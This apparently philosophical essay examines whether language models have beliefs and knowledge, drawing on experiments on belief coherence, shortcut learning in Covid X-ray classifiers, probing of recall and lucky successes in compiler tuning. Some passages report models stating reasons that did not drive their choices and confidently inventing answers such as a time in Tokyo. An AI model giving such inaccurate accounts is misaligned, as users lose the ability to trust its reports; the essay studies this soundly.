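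### Two experiments on what models do

Someone who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, order a test, and accept a bet on the result at good odds. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for this pattern in nine language models, using three kinds of problem with 500 cases of each. In each case, a model had to judge from a patient's data whether to test for chronic kidney disease, judge from part of a game of Werewolf whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf, or predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

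The model was asked sixteen questions about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rougher rating of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions formed four matched sets of three. In one set, for example, the model might have to act if the probability of disease was above one third, decide whether to act given that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and decide whether to take a bet that would win 2 points if the patient was ill and lose 1 point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of illness, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than one third. An agent with a definite *p* that cares only about the stated costs and points will decide the same way all three times.

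Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen answers about a case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision they assumed that

log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, with *b* > 0,

where *a* and *b* stay the same from case to case. So a higher *z* can only make the model more likely to act. Without some such restriction the exercise would be empty, because a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. They estimated the rule from some of the cases. In new cases they inferred *z* from the model's probability judgments and predicted its decisions, and then did the same in the other direction.

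For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

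These results are good evidence of coherence and use, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no question, but they do not distinguish language models from much simpler machines. A ten-line program that calculates a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compares it with a threshold would pass the test perfectly. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its actions on the assumption that it is rational, so they would say that this program has a belief too, though only about one thing. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

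Another experiment suggests that the believer, if there is one, may not be the trained model itself. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with one model about one patient can therefore contain one true belief and one false one.

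Freedman and Toni examined the reasons that models give for their choices. In one task, a model had to choose which of two drugs would do the most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better in every respect. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from the model's choices on 400 problems and used the weights to predict its choices on 100 others. They also inferred which attribute had driven each choice. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, A scores 2 and B scores 3. The model should therefore choose B, and safety is the attribute driving the choice.

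The weights predicted 80.4% of choices across four models, each with and without extended reasoning, and three subjects (drugs, public policy and software). The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes, but where one attribute was clearly ahead, models still named another in 11% of cases. In 314 mismatches, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute and asked again. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

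The weights look more like priorities than beliefs, but because the prompt sets the goal, a heavy weight on efficacy can be read as a belief that efficacy does most for patients over five years. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of "superficial belief". They take the term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to show a stable pattern of outward behaviour. They add that their evidence does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

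The two studies are compatible, because a capable model can state fairly accurately how likely it believes something is and still give the wrong reason for what it does. So a valid proof written by a model is some evidence that it believes the conclusion, but much weaker evidence that it believes the conclusion because of the proof.

### The case against

Many people think that language models have no beliefs. The simplest argument is that these models compute which words are likely to come next. "Vienna" is likely after "The capital of Austria is" because people often write it there, so a model that has picked this up has learned about people's writing, not about Austria. The same model will give "flat" a high probability when asked to continue a speech by someone who thinks the earth is flat.

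The flat-earth example shows that the probability of the next word can't be the belief, but something else in the model might be. In the kidney experiment, the model had to apply what it had learned from text to a particular patient's data, and a single number predicted both what it said and how it bet. Even if the model was imitating a sensible doctor, as a sceptic may answer, the imitation does what we wanted a belief analogue to do, as long as it extends to new cases and new kinds of decision.

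DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, states that language models lack beliefs, and argues at greater length that their training makes them indifferent to truth. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident and complete ones, so the model learns to produce these whether or not it has any basis for them. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model without access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. and withdrew the answer as soon as the user questioned it. The model does not seem to have had a belief about the time in Tokyo. However, DeVilling takes the idea of indifference to truth from Harry Frankfurt's work on bullshit, and Frankfurt's bullshitter has plenty of beliefs but does not care whether what he says agrees with them. If a model is indifferent in the same way, its assertions are a poor guide to what it believes, but it could still have beliefs.

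Other critics point to incoherence. Smolin and Wilder cite findings that language models make contradictory choices when a problem is reworded, act against their stated beliefs, and give probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do all of these things too. This reply works only up to a point, because a sufficiently incoherent system would have no beliefs at all, and by their own evidence some of the weaker models come close to that.

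Searle's objection is different, because no improvement in behaviour could answer it. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man does not, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room. Whoever is right, the argument is about understanding, which McCarthy did not claim for his thermostat and Kim does not claim for the belief analogue. Experiments like those of 2026 can show that a model has a state that works like a belief, and they have produced fairly good though incomplete evidence of this for the most capable models on some kinds of question. If belief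 in the full sense requires understanding, however, such experiments cannot establish that a model has beliefs in that sense.

### Is true belief enough?

If thermostats have beliefs and true belief is enough for knowledge, then thermostats know when rooms are cold. Crispin Sartwell argued in two papers, from 1991 and 1992, that true belief is enough, though he was writing about people. Few philosophers agree, but Martens, in *Confidence in Unwarranted Knowledge*, counts Jaakko Hintikka and Alvin Goldman among those who have held some version of the view.

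Aikin (2010), in *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*, sets out Sartwell's case in order to attack it. The case begins with two examples. A mathematician sees the solution to a problem in a flash, without a proof. A mother believes that her son is innocent of murder despite mounting evidence against him, and he is innocent. Sartwell thinks both know. He concedes that such examples would show at most that knowledge does not require justification, and he uses them only to shift the burden of proof before giving his main argument.

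1. Justification is valuable either only as a means to true belief or for its own sake.
2. If it is only a means to true belief, it is a test for whether someone has knowledge and not a part of knowledge.
3. If it is valuable for its own sake, knowledge combines two goals that can conflict, which makes it an incoherent notion.
4. So justification is not a part of knowledge, and knowledge is merely true belief.

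Aikin rejects the third premise. A good sport has to play well and follow the rules. These goals can conflict, since a player can sometimes do better by cheating. The conflict explains why good sports are rare, but nobody thinks it makes the idea of a good sport incoherent.

The second premise is harder to reject for reliabilists and others who think justification matters because it leads to truth. Le Morvan (2002) observes in *Is mere true belief knowledge?* that Sartwell builds his case on points made by philosophers who deny his conclusion, including Goldman and BonJour. Aikin does not defend externalists here, but they can reply that a means to a goal may also be part of an achievement. Climbing is a means of getting to the top of a mountain, but someone who gets there by helicopter has not climbed it. Similarly, someone who reaches a truth by luck may lack knowledge even if the only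 point of being reliable is to reach truths.

The conclusion also doesn't follow yet, because even if justification is not part of knowledge, something else might be, such as the absence of luck. Sartwell tries to deal with lucky guesses by denying that a guess is a belief. In a passage quoted in *Defining Knowledge*, he writes that "no belief stands in isolation". His example is that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, without having related beliefs. Someone who calls tails before a coin toss has no related beliefs to support the call, so on Sartwell's view the call is not a belief, and therefore not knowledge even if the coin lands tails.

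This is plausible for coin tosses, but lucky beliefs are not always guesses. Aikin describes Carl, who loves the number three, believes wholeheartedly in its power, and bets his house on it at keno. Three comes up. Carl's belief was true and connected with his other beliefs about the number, but he did not know that three would win. The casino may politely let him say that he knew, since only the result affects the payout, but his wife will want to hear what reason he had. Gettier's Smith, with the ten coins, is not guessing either. If Sartwell replied that Carl's other beliefs do not support this one in the right way, he would be reintroducing justification as part of belief.

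William Lycan objected that Sartwell's view leaves no room for modesty. Suppose Anna accepts the view and is aware that she believes it will rain. She takes that belief to be true, and her theory counts true belief as knowledge, so she must think she knows it will rain. The same goes for every other belief she is aware of having, but a modest person thinks some of her beliefs fall short of knowledge. Lycan took this as a refutation. Aikin points out that the argument assumes only that someone accepts the theory, not that the theory is true, so it shows at most that nobody can accept the theory and stay modest. He goes on to argue that a correct theory of knowledge would not make people worse judges of what they know, and that this one is therefore false. But if Sartwell is right, "I know it" claims no more than "I believe it, and it is true", so saying it is not immodest. Martens also thinks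 Lycan's objection fails, because it equivocates.

Goldman defends a weaker claim, that there is one sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. A teacher who asks a class for the capital of Austria counts a pupil who answers correctly as knowing it, without asking for evidence. Le Morvan, in *Goldman on Knowledge as True Belief*, replies that the teacher probably assumes the pupil has some justification. This seems right, and it matters for machines because researchers often test language models this way. According to *Defining Knowledge*, many of them credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills a blank in a sentence. A teacher can safely assume that a pupil who says "Vienna" has read or heard it somewhere reliable, but the same assumption about a machine needs checking.

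### Five definitions and a platypus

*Defining Knowledge* adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and tests some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals.

| Philosopher credited | A model knows *p* if | Result for Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | Does not know |
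| Robert Nozick | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and has a justification that people can at least partly interpret | Knows |
| Timothy Williamson | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tried |
| Linda Zagzebski | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* from a concern for truth alone | Not tried |
| J. L. Austin | The model probably meets the first definition for *p* and for its relevant consequences | Knows |

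Llama-3 answered yes when asked whether platypuses are mammals. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the first definition. It met the second because, when asked to explain step by step, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and added that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. It met the last because the conflicting belief, that mammals do not lay eggs, is true of most mammals.

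The contradiction may be only apparent. People say "mammals do not lay eggs" while allowing for exceptions, as they do when they say that birds fly, and Llama-3 named the exception when it had room to. The researchers also used only the model's single most likely answer to each question, which reveals little about its confidence. They tested one consequence, that platypuses have hair or fur, and acknowledge that a proper test would need many more. In any case, the first definition is too strict. No person believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so by this standard nobody would know that platypuses are mammals. Sartwell's own requirement, that a belief be accompanied by some related beliefs, is much weaker.

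Some of the other attributions are also loose. *Defining Knowledge* attributes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick, but he defended a truth-tracking account, on which a person knows *p* only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. It also says that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, although Gettier's paper came out in 1963 and Nozick published his account in 1981. Williamson does hold that knowledge cannot be analysed into belief plus further conditions, but he also holds that only truths can be known, and the "knowledge bank" could contain falsehoods. The definitions are worth discussing whoever held them, but the results do not show what these philosophers would have said about Llama-3.

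The same researchers surveyed philosophers and computer scientists. 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the definition credited to Zagzebski, which ties knowledge to intellectual virtue. They divided over plain true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected. The questionnaire left out the demand that the model believe all the consequences. The two groups also divided over whether language models know anything.

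| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Language models know now: yes | 11% | 34% |
| Language models know now: no | 54% | 31% |
| Language models could know in theory: yes | 24% | 55% |
| Language models could know in theory: no | 33% | 21% |

*Defining Knowledge* reports 100 respondents in its abstract and 105 in its text, of whom about 53 were philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The 11% and the 34% therefore represent about six philosophers and thirteen computer scientists. In a random sample of this size, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more. The researchers instead recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. "Now" meant 2024. The survey shows that some specialists in both fields disagreed about machine knowledge that year, but it can't establish how common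 each opinion was.

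## When a correct answer is only lucky

A clock stopped at 8:14 days ago. Someone who doesn't know it is broken looks at it when the time happens to be 8:14 and correctly believes that it is 8:14. She has a good reason for her belief, because clocks are usually right, but she does not know the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses this familiar example to explain what can be wrong with a machine's correct answers. A temperature sensor jammed at 20 degrees has much the same problem. Its reading is true when the air happens to be at 20 degrees, but it would have shown 20 at any other temperature too.

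Luck is often harmless. Suppose the clock is working, and she looks up at it only because a door slams. She is lucky to see the clock, but once she has seen it, it is not luck that she is right about the time. Duncan Pritchard calls this evidential luck, and contrasts it with veritic luck, where the belief is true by luck. Veritic luck is why someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. A learning program can have evidential luck too. If a hospital happens to find a box of carefully labelled X-rays in its cellar and trains a program on them, the fact that the box might have stayed lost doesn't make the program's diagnoses any worse.

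### Reliability, sensitivity, safety and competence

Peter Unger proposed in 1968 that someone knows a thing if it is "not at all accidental" that she is right about it. This is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open which correct beliefs are accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several attempts to make it more exact.

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. He didn't specify exactly what share must be true, only that it can be less than 100% and must be well above 50%. Perception, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, but wishful thinking and guesswork don't. Kim's non-luckiness condition is a similar kind of requirement.

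Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition requires that if the particular belief had been false, the person would not have held it. The woman with the stopped clock fails this test, because at 8:20 she would still have believed that it was 8:14.

Safety, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Pritchard have defended in different versions, requires that the belief could not easily have been false. A belief is safe if it is true in every situation that differs only slightly from the actual one and in which the person forms the same belief in the same way. The belief about the time is unsafe because she could easily have looked up a few minutes later, when it would have been false.

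Sensitivity and safety can differ when the possibility of error is remote. Suppose a program logs "backup complete" after sending the last file, without checking that the disk has stored it. If the disk had failed at that moment, the log would still show "complete", so the entry is not sensitive. But disks hardly ever fail at that moment, so the entry is safe. Most people would say that an engineer who reads the log knows that the backup is complete, and Sosa preferred safety partly because of cases like this.

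Sosa and Linda Zagzebski also require that the belief be true because of some competence of the believer. An arrow can hit the target through the archer's skill, or because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true through competence. Zagzebski speaks of intellectual virtues, which include caring about the truth and are therefore harder to find in a machine. The woman with the stopped clock believes that it is 8:14 because she is good at reading clocks, but her belief is true only by coincidence.

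### Two classifiers

Suppose a disease affects 2% of a clinic's patients, and a program labels every patient healthy. The program is right about 98% of them but detects no cases. Vandenburgh points out that any program that rarely reports such a disease will be highly accurate, even if its answers have little or nothing to do with who is ill.

The other classifier was real. In 2020, several groups published programs that seemed to detect Covid in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a neural network in the same way to find out what it would learn. Their 112,120 X-rays without Covid all came from one American hospital. The 408 X-rays with Covid came from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between these sources was therefore also a difference between patients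 with and without Covid. (A program that always answered "no Covid" would have been right about 99.6% of this collection.)

DeGrave and colleagues scored their networks by the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with Covid above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5, as does giving every X-ray the same answer, and perfect ranking scores 1. On new X-rays from the sources used in training, the networks scored above 0.99. The researchers also trained networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the images with and without Covid came from more similar hospitals. They then tested each kind of network on the other collection. The scores fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

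To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays. Hospitals mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter, and the style of the letter differed between the sources. When they swapped the letter on one X-ray without Covid for the letter from an X-ray with Covid, the network's estimated probability of Covid rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Patients with Covid also tended to have their shoulders at the very top of the image. Moving the shoulders there in an X-ray without Covid raised the estimate from about one in 76,000 to one in 120.

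These edits show that medically irrelevant features affected the output, but they do not show that the network ignored the lungs. The network still gave an estimate of 98.8% for a Covid-positive X-ray with the other source's letter on it. The regions that most influenced the output sometimes included the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from genuine signs of disease.

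Edits also reveal only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to test. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray can serve as shortcuts too, which swapping letters would not reveal. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that it was safe to assume clinical use of such programs was "rare or nonexistent".

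### Where the four conditions disagree

If the first program labels a healthy patient healthy, and the network labels a patient with Covid positive, both answers are true.

| Condition | "Healthy", from the program that always gives this answer | "Positive", from the Covid network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Met, since 98% of its answers are right | Met for X-rays from the original sources, doubtful elsewhere |
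| Sensitivity | Not met, since an ill patient would get the same answer | Depends on what else would have been different without Covid |
| Safety | Depends on how easily this patient could have been ill | Depends on how easily someone without Covid could have had a similar X-ray |
| Competence | Not met | Met only if the signs in the lungs account for this answer |

Reliability gives the wrong result for the first program, and the problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. If one patient in a million has it, the program is right 99.9999% of the time. A reliabilist can answer that we should also count the share of ill patients a test detects, which here is zero. Doctors call this share the test's sensitivity, and it resembles Nozick's condition in statistical form. The answer is sensible, but a reliabilist who gives it can no longer claim that a high share of true results is enough.

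Safety is too lenient here in a different way. Suppose two patients are healthy, but one has just spent a month alone in a lighthouse and the other shares an office with three infected people. The program's answer about the first patient is safe because he could not easily have been ill, while its answer about the office worker is unsafe. But the program did the same thing in both cases, and it seems to know nothing about either patient. One might therefore require competence as well as safety.

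Whether the Covid network's answer was sensitive depends on what else would have been different if the patient had not had Covid. In the collection used for training, her X-ray would not have appeared in an article about Covid. It would probably have come from an ordinary hospital with different letters on its X-rays, and the network would have labelled it negative, so on this reading the answer was sensitive. In a hospital that takes everyone's X-rays on the same machine, her X-ray would have had the same letter whether or not she was ill, so an answer based on the letter would not have been sensitive. Editing an X-ray avoids this ambiguity by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed, which is closer to the situation in that hospital.

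The disagreement affects which of Kim's requirements excludes the lookup table that stores a correct "30%" for rain. If non-luckiness only requires being right most of the time, the table meets that requirement, and Kim needs self-assurance to exclude it. Nozick's condition would exclude the table without self-assurance, because the table would still print "30%" if the climate had been wetter.

### Reliable without knowledge: the Blue Bus

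Vandenburgh argues that a program can be reliable and still leave its users without knowledge. His main comparison is with a hypothetical court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that blamed Blue Bus in every such case would be right far more often than wrong. But most people think the court would not know that a Blue Bus caused the crash, and should look for a witness before making anyone pay.

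The argument is roughly that statistics about bus operations cannot give knowledge of who caused this particular crash, because they are not connected to it. Some reliable programs produce their answers from features equally unconnected to the case, such as the space around a patient's shoulders, so a user who believes these answers is in the same position as the court. Vandenburgh adds that we need knowledge before we stop inquiring or act, so we should not trust such a program even if it is usually right.

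*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a real case, using X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. A trivial rule that did not use the X-rays and ranked patients only by the rate in their own hospital system scored 0.861 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A neural network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the combined X-rays, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when ranking patients within one system. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from recognizing the hospital, although the scores alone do not prove this.

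The Blue Bus case is a weaker objection to machines that output probabilities. We can learn from the company's share of the traffic that a bus picked at random in the city has an 80% chance of being blue, but not that a Blue Bus caused the crash. The claim about the random bus is the kind of proposition Kim has in mind, and statistics are the right evidence for it. A machine would go wrong only if it used the same 80% for a crash on a street where the other company runs nearly all the buses, just as the forecaster in the seaside town went wrong by ignoring the wind.

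Shortcuts are also hard to separate from legitimate clues. Vandenburgh describes a program that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the picture. It may be very reliable in the wild, but it would mistake a warbler in front of a lake for a gull. Birdwatchers use habitat too, and rightly, because gulls spend more time near water. The style of a letter on an X-ray is a worse clue because a hospital can change it without making anyone ill or well. Vandenburgh acknowledges in a footnote that animals and their backgrounds are not independent. He needs to distinguish correlations that would hold in similar situations from those that would not, which is again a question of safety.

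### From the user to the machine, and a reliabilist reply

Vandenburgh writes about what users are in a position to know. To apply his argument to the program, we have to suppose that it has something that functions as a belief about the patient. A classifier that outputs one number meets few of McCarthy's criteria for having beliefs. If we grant it a belief, the safety part of the argument carries over easily. As long as the user accepts every output, she and the program are wrong in the same situations. They differ only if she could easily have consulted a different program, for example because she picked one blindly. Her belief may then be unsafe even though the program's answer is safe.

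The competence part of the argument is harder to apply to the program. A doctor may come to know the diagnosis partly because she is competent at choosing and checking programs, a competence the program itself lacks. If she carelessly trusts an untested program, that doesn't make the program any less competent. The last step of the argument, about when to stop inquiring, doesn't apply to a classifier at all, because a classifier never decides whether to order another test.

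Vandenburgh argues against the computational reliabilists, who hold that we are justified in believing a program's outputs if the program is reliable. As he reports their view, they can accept almost everything that DeGrave and colleagues found. They require a program to be reliable where people use it, and high scores on a curated set of images do not establish that. Durán and Formanek, who developed the view, also ask for evidence such as a history of successful use, tests of robustness and the support of experts. A reliabilist can add that odd features in the program's workings matter only if they make it less accurate in the hospitals that use it.

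This seems to me a good reply for the hospital manager who has to decide whether to buy the program.

It is weaker as an account of knowledge, because a good record can still depend on the kind of luck that the four conditions are meant to exclude. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could use the patient's position as a shortcut in both of their collections, and could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had Covid in both places, a network could gain accuracy in both by recognizing men. This would improve its results in a test at a new hospital, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about a male patient's lungs.

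### Which method, and which alternatives are near

Whether a process counts as reliable depends on how we describe it. The woman with the stopped clock was reading a clock, which is a reliable process, but she was also reading a broken clock, which is right for only two minutes a day. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Olsson quotes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's complaint that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" without a principled way to choose.

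Part of the problem is easier for machines, because a trained network's weights specify it exactly. But the Covid network had the same weights when it scored above 0.99 and when it scored below 0.8, so we still have to choose the circumstances in which to judge its reliability. With language models, even the method is unclear, because the answer can depend heavily on the reasoning the model has just written, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. We could count either the model alone or the model together with that reasoning as the method, and one may be much more reliable than the other.

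Safety has a parallel difficulty, since we have to decide which situations are similar enough to count. Vandenburgh gives two reasons why we can't measure this similarity by comparing data. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of her X-ray might have changed, though the situation would have been nearly the same. A hacker could also have replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of the first patient's, which would make the data identical in a very different situation.

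He suggests that a situation is near if its probability is high enough, given the program's output and the place where people use it. Suppose a program recognizes Covid well but also labels patients with SARS, a related disease, as having Covid. Its Covid diagnoses are safe where SARS is almost unknown. In a hospital with many SARS patients they are all unsafe, including the correct ones, although the program is the same. Goldman described a similar case in 1976, in which a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts. The driver's belief that it is a barn is unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a fake. But his good eyesight seems to explain why he is right, so his belief may be competent without being safe.

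Vandenburgh applies the same suggestion to attacks on image classifiers, some of which succeed by changing a single pixel. He thinks such attacks undermine knowledge only where somebody is likely to carry them out. After all, a zoo could fool most visitors by painting mules to look like zebras, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know that the zebras they see are zebras.

But a probability threshold makes safety depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose a possibility is near if its probability is at least 5%. If 6% of the patients whom a program labels as having Covid really have SARS, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe. If instead ten rarer diseases account for 1% each, none of them is near and the diagnoses count as safe, although the program is wrong 10% of the time. We could avoid this by treating "some disease other than Covid" as one possibility. Safety would then require only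 that the program's Covid diagnoses be right more than 95% of the time in this hospital, which is hard to distinguish from reliability in a narrow range of circumstances.

### Why theorems are too easy

Mathematical truths are a problem for both safety and sensitivity. The number 84 could not have been prime, so the belief that it is not prime could not have been false and is trivially safe, however someone arrived at it. Nozick's sensitivity test depends on what that person would have believed if 84 had been prime, and that question has no clear answer.

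Suppose one program answers "not prime" to every number, and another tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root. Both are right about 84. The usual way to distinguish them is to ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about another question. Only the first program would have been wrong about 83. So we should assess a method across a range of similar questions, even though the answer to each is a necessary truth.

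The range of questions matters as much here as it did for hospitals. Of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, 78,498 are prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is right for about 92% of them. If people ask it only about even numbers greater than two, it is always right. On those questions it is as safe as the program that divides, and the two differ only in competence. So a correct theorem from a language model is weak evidence of knowledge until we have tested the model on similar statements, including false ones that look just as plausible.

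### Recall, reading and guessing

Researchers can sometimes find out which method a language model used to produce an answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) wanted to tell whether a model had recalled an answer from its training or read it in the text it was given. They used passages from Wikipedia and three small models with seven or eight billion weights each. For each passage, they picked a name and tested whether the model could supply it without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

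While the model answered, the researchers recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model was recalling or reading. The best probes scored about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helped distinguish the two cases, but not nearly enough to explain the probes' scores.

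Brink and colleagues also checked whether the probe relied on a shortcut. When they gave a model an irrelevant paragraph along with a question it could answer from memory, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not merely detecting that there was a paragraph. Its score fell to 0.724 when the irrelevant paragraph happened to contain the right answer. Models that relied on a misleading paragraph when the question required memory were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong.

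The probe helps with the generality problem because it provides evidence about the method behind a particular answer, but it does not separate recall from guessing. Brink and colleagues counted a name as known if the model produced it in response to at least one of three prompts. A model that guesses independently each time, with a 10% chance of being right, would be right at least once in about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). The rule suited their purpose of keeping anything the model might remember out of the reading examples, but it lets lucky guesses into the recall examples.

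Requiring three correct answers out of three would reduce the 27% to 0.1%, but only if the guesses were independent. A model that always guesses "France" when asked for a country would give the same answer to every wording of the question, so it would appear to know whenever the answer was France. To detect this, we would also have to ask questions whose answers are other countries, just as we had to ask the prime-number program about 83.

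### Right for the wrong reason

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether a model that succeeds also understands why. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. In one task, the model had to make small numerical programs run faster. In each of ten rounds, it received measurements from the processor, proposed an explanation of what was slowing the program down, and chose one of twelve changes to the instructions given to the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. He counted the change as successful if the program ran faster, and the explanation as successful if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

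The other task had the same form, but the model chose among 24 changes to the settings of a small image-recognition network to improve its training. The model could see directly how the training was going, whereas the processor measurements gave only indirect signs of what was slowing a program down.

| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Making programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
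| Improving a network's training | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages for the first task cover the same rounds, the model succeeded even though its explanation failed in at least 31% of rounds, or at least 43% of its successes. In one example, it tried to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.17%. Chacón Sartori calls such successes lucky and argues that, in Sosa's terms, they are accurate but not apt.

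That conclusion does not follow from the wrong explanations alone. A cook who thinks that searing a steak seals in the juices is mistaken, but she is right that searing will make it taste better, and she has cooked enough steaks to know it. Chacón Sartori himself suggests that the model had picked up good rules of thumb from decades of text about compilers. If so, its choice of action may have been competent and only its explanation bad. To tell whether the model was just lucky, we would need to compare it with a program that chooses among the twelve changes at random.

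Chacón Sartori estimates that the percentages for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can change by coincidence or miss a real effect. In a further experiment on compiler tasks, he varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. Average action success was 33% with five rounds and 20% with ten, and he does not explain why these figures are so far below 72%. The two tasks also differed in more than what the model could observe, so the contrast between them may have other causes.

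A correct explanation in the training task can also be lucky. In one round, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of method, but its remedy raised the network's error on new images from 0.77 to 1.17. The model may have based its diagnosis on the measurements, or on the fact that people often blame that method for instability. To find out, one could alter the measurements and check whether the diagnosis changed, much as DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays. A good doctor who can diagnose a disease but not treat it knows this and refers the patient to someone else. Chacón Sartori thinks the model instead recommends remedies with the same confidence whether or not they are likely to work, but his two success rates do not measure confidence, so they cannot confirm this.

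## Whether a knower must be sure

A good doctor is sure of some of her diagnoses and unsure of others, and she may seem to know only the ones she is sure of. According to Ayer's *Knowing as Having the Right to be Sure* (1956), someone knows that something is so if and only if it is true, she is sure of it, and she has the right to be sure.

The last condition is there because people can be sure for bad reasons. Ayer imagined a superstitious man who walks under a ladder, becomes convinced that some misfortune will follow, and turns out to be right. The man does not know that misfortune will follow, because his kind of reasoning is not generally reliable.

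Ayer's definition does not specify how people earn the right to be sure. They may have a proof, have seen the thing themselves, or have heard of it from a good witness, and whether this is enough depends on the case. Ayer thought that if a man kept predicting lottery results correctly without any method, and his run of successes was impressive enough, we might well say that he knew which number would win and grant him the right to be sure for his success alone. He accepted that others might refuse, and that nobody could prove them wrong.

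By this standard a machine could earn the right to be sure through a good record, even one that only its users had kept, but it would still have to be sure. Being sure does not separate knowledge from luck in Ayer's example, because the lottery predictor and a lucky guesser may be in the same state of mind. Gettier also pointed out that his argument works against Ayer's definition. Smith can be completely sure that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and have every right to be sure, yet be right only by luck.

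One reason to require that a knower be sure appears in a passage from Ayer's book, quoted in *Lecture Supplement on A.J. Ayer’s “Knowing As The Right to Be Sure”* (Hauptli, 2013). Ayer wrote that it is inconsistent to say "I know but I may be wrong", because the speaker offers a guarantee with "I know" and withdraws it with "I may be wrong". This explains why people who are unsure should not say that they know, but it does not follow that they don't know. A witness who says "I think the car was red, but I may be wrong" has given no guarantee, and she may still know that the car was red.

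### What a machine could be sure of

"The machine is sure" can mean several things. Suppose a program that identifies mushrooms from photographs labels one of them a death cap.

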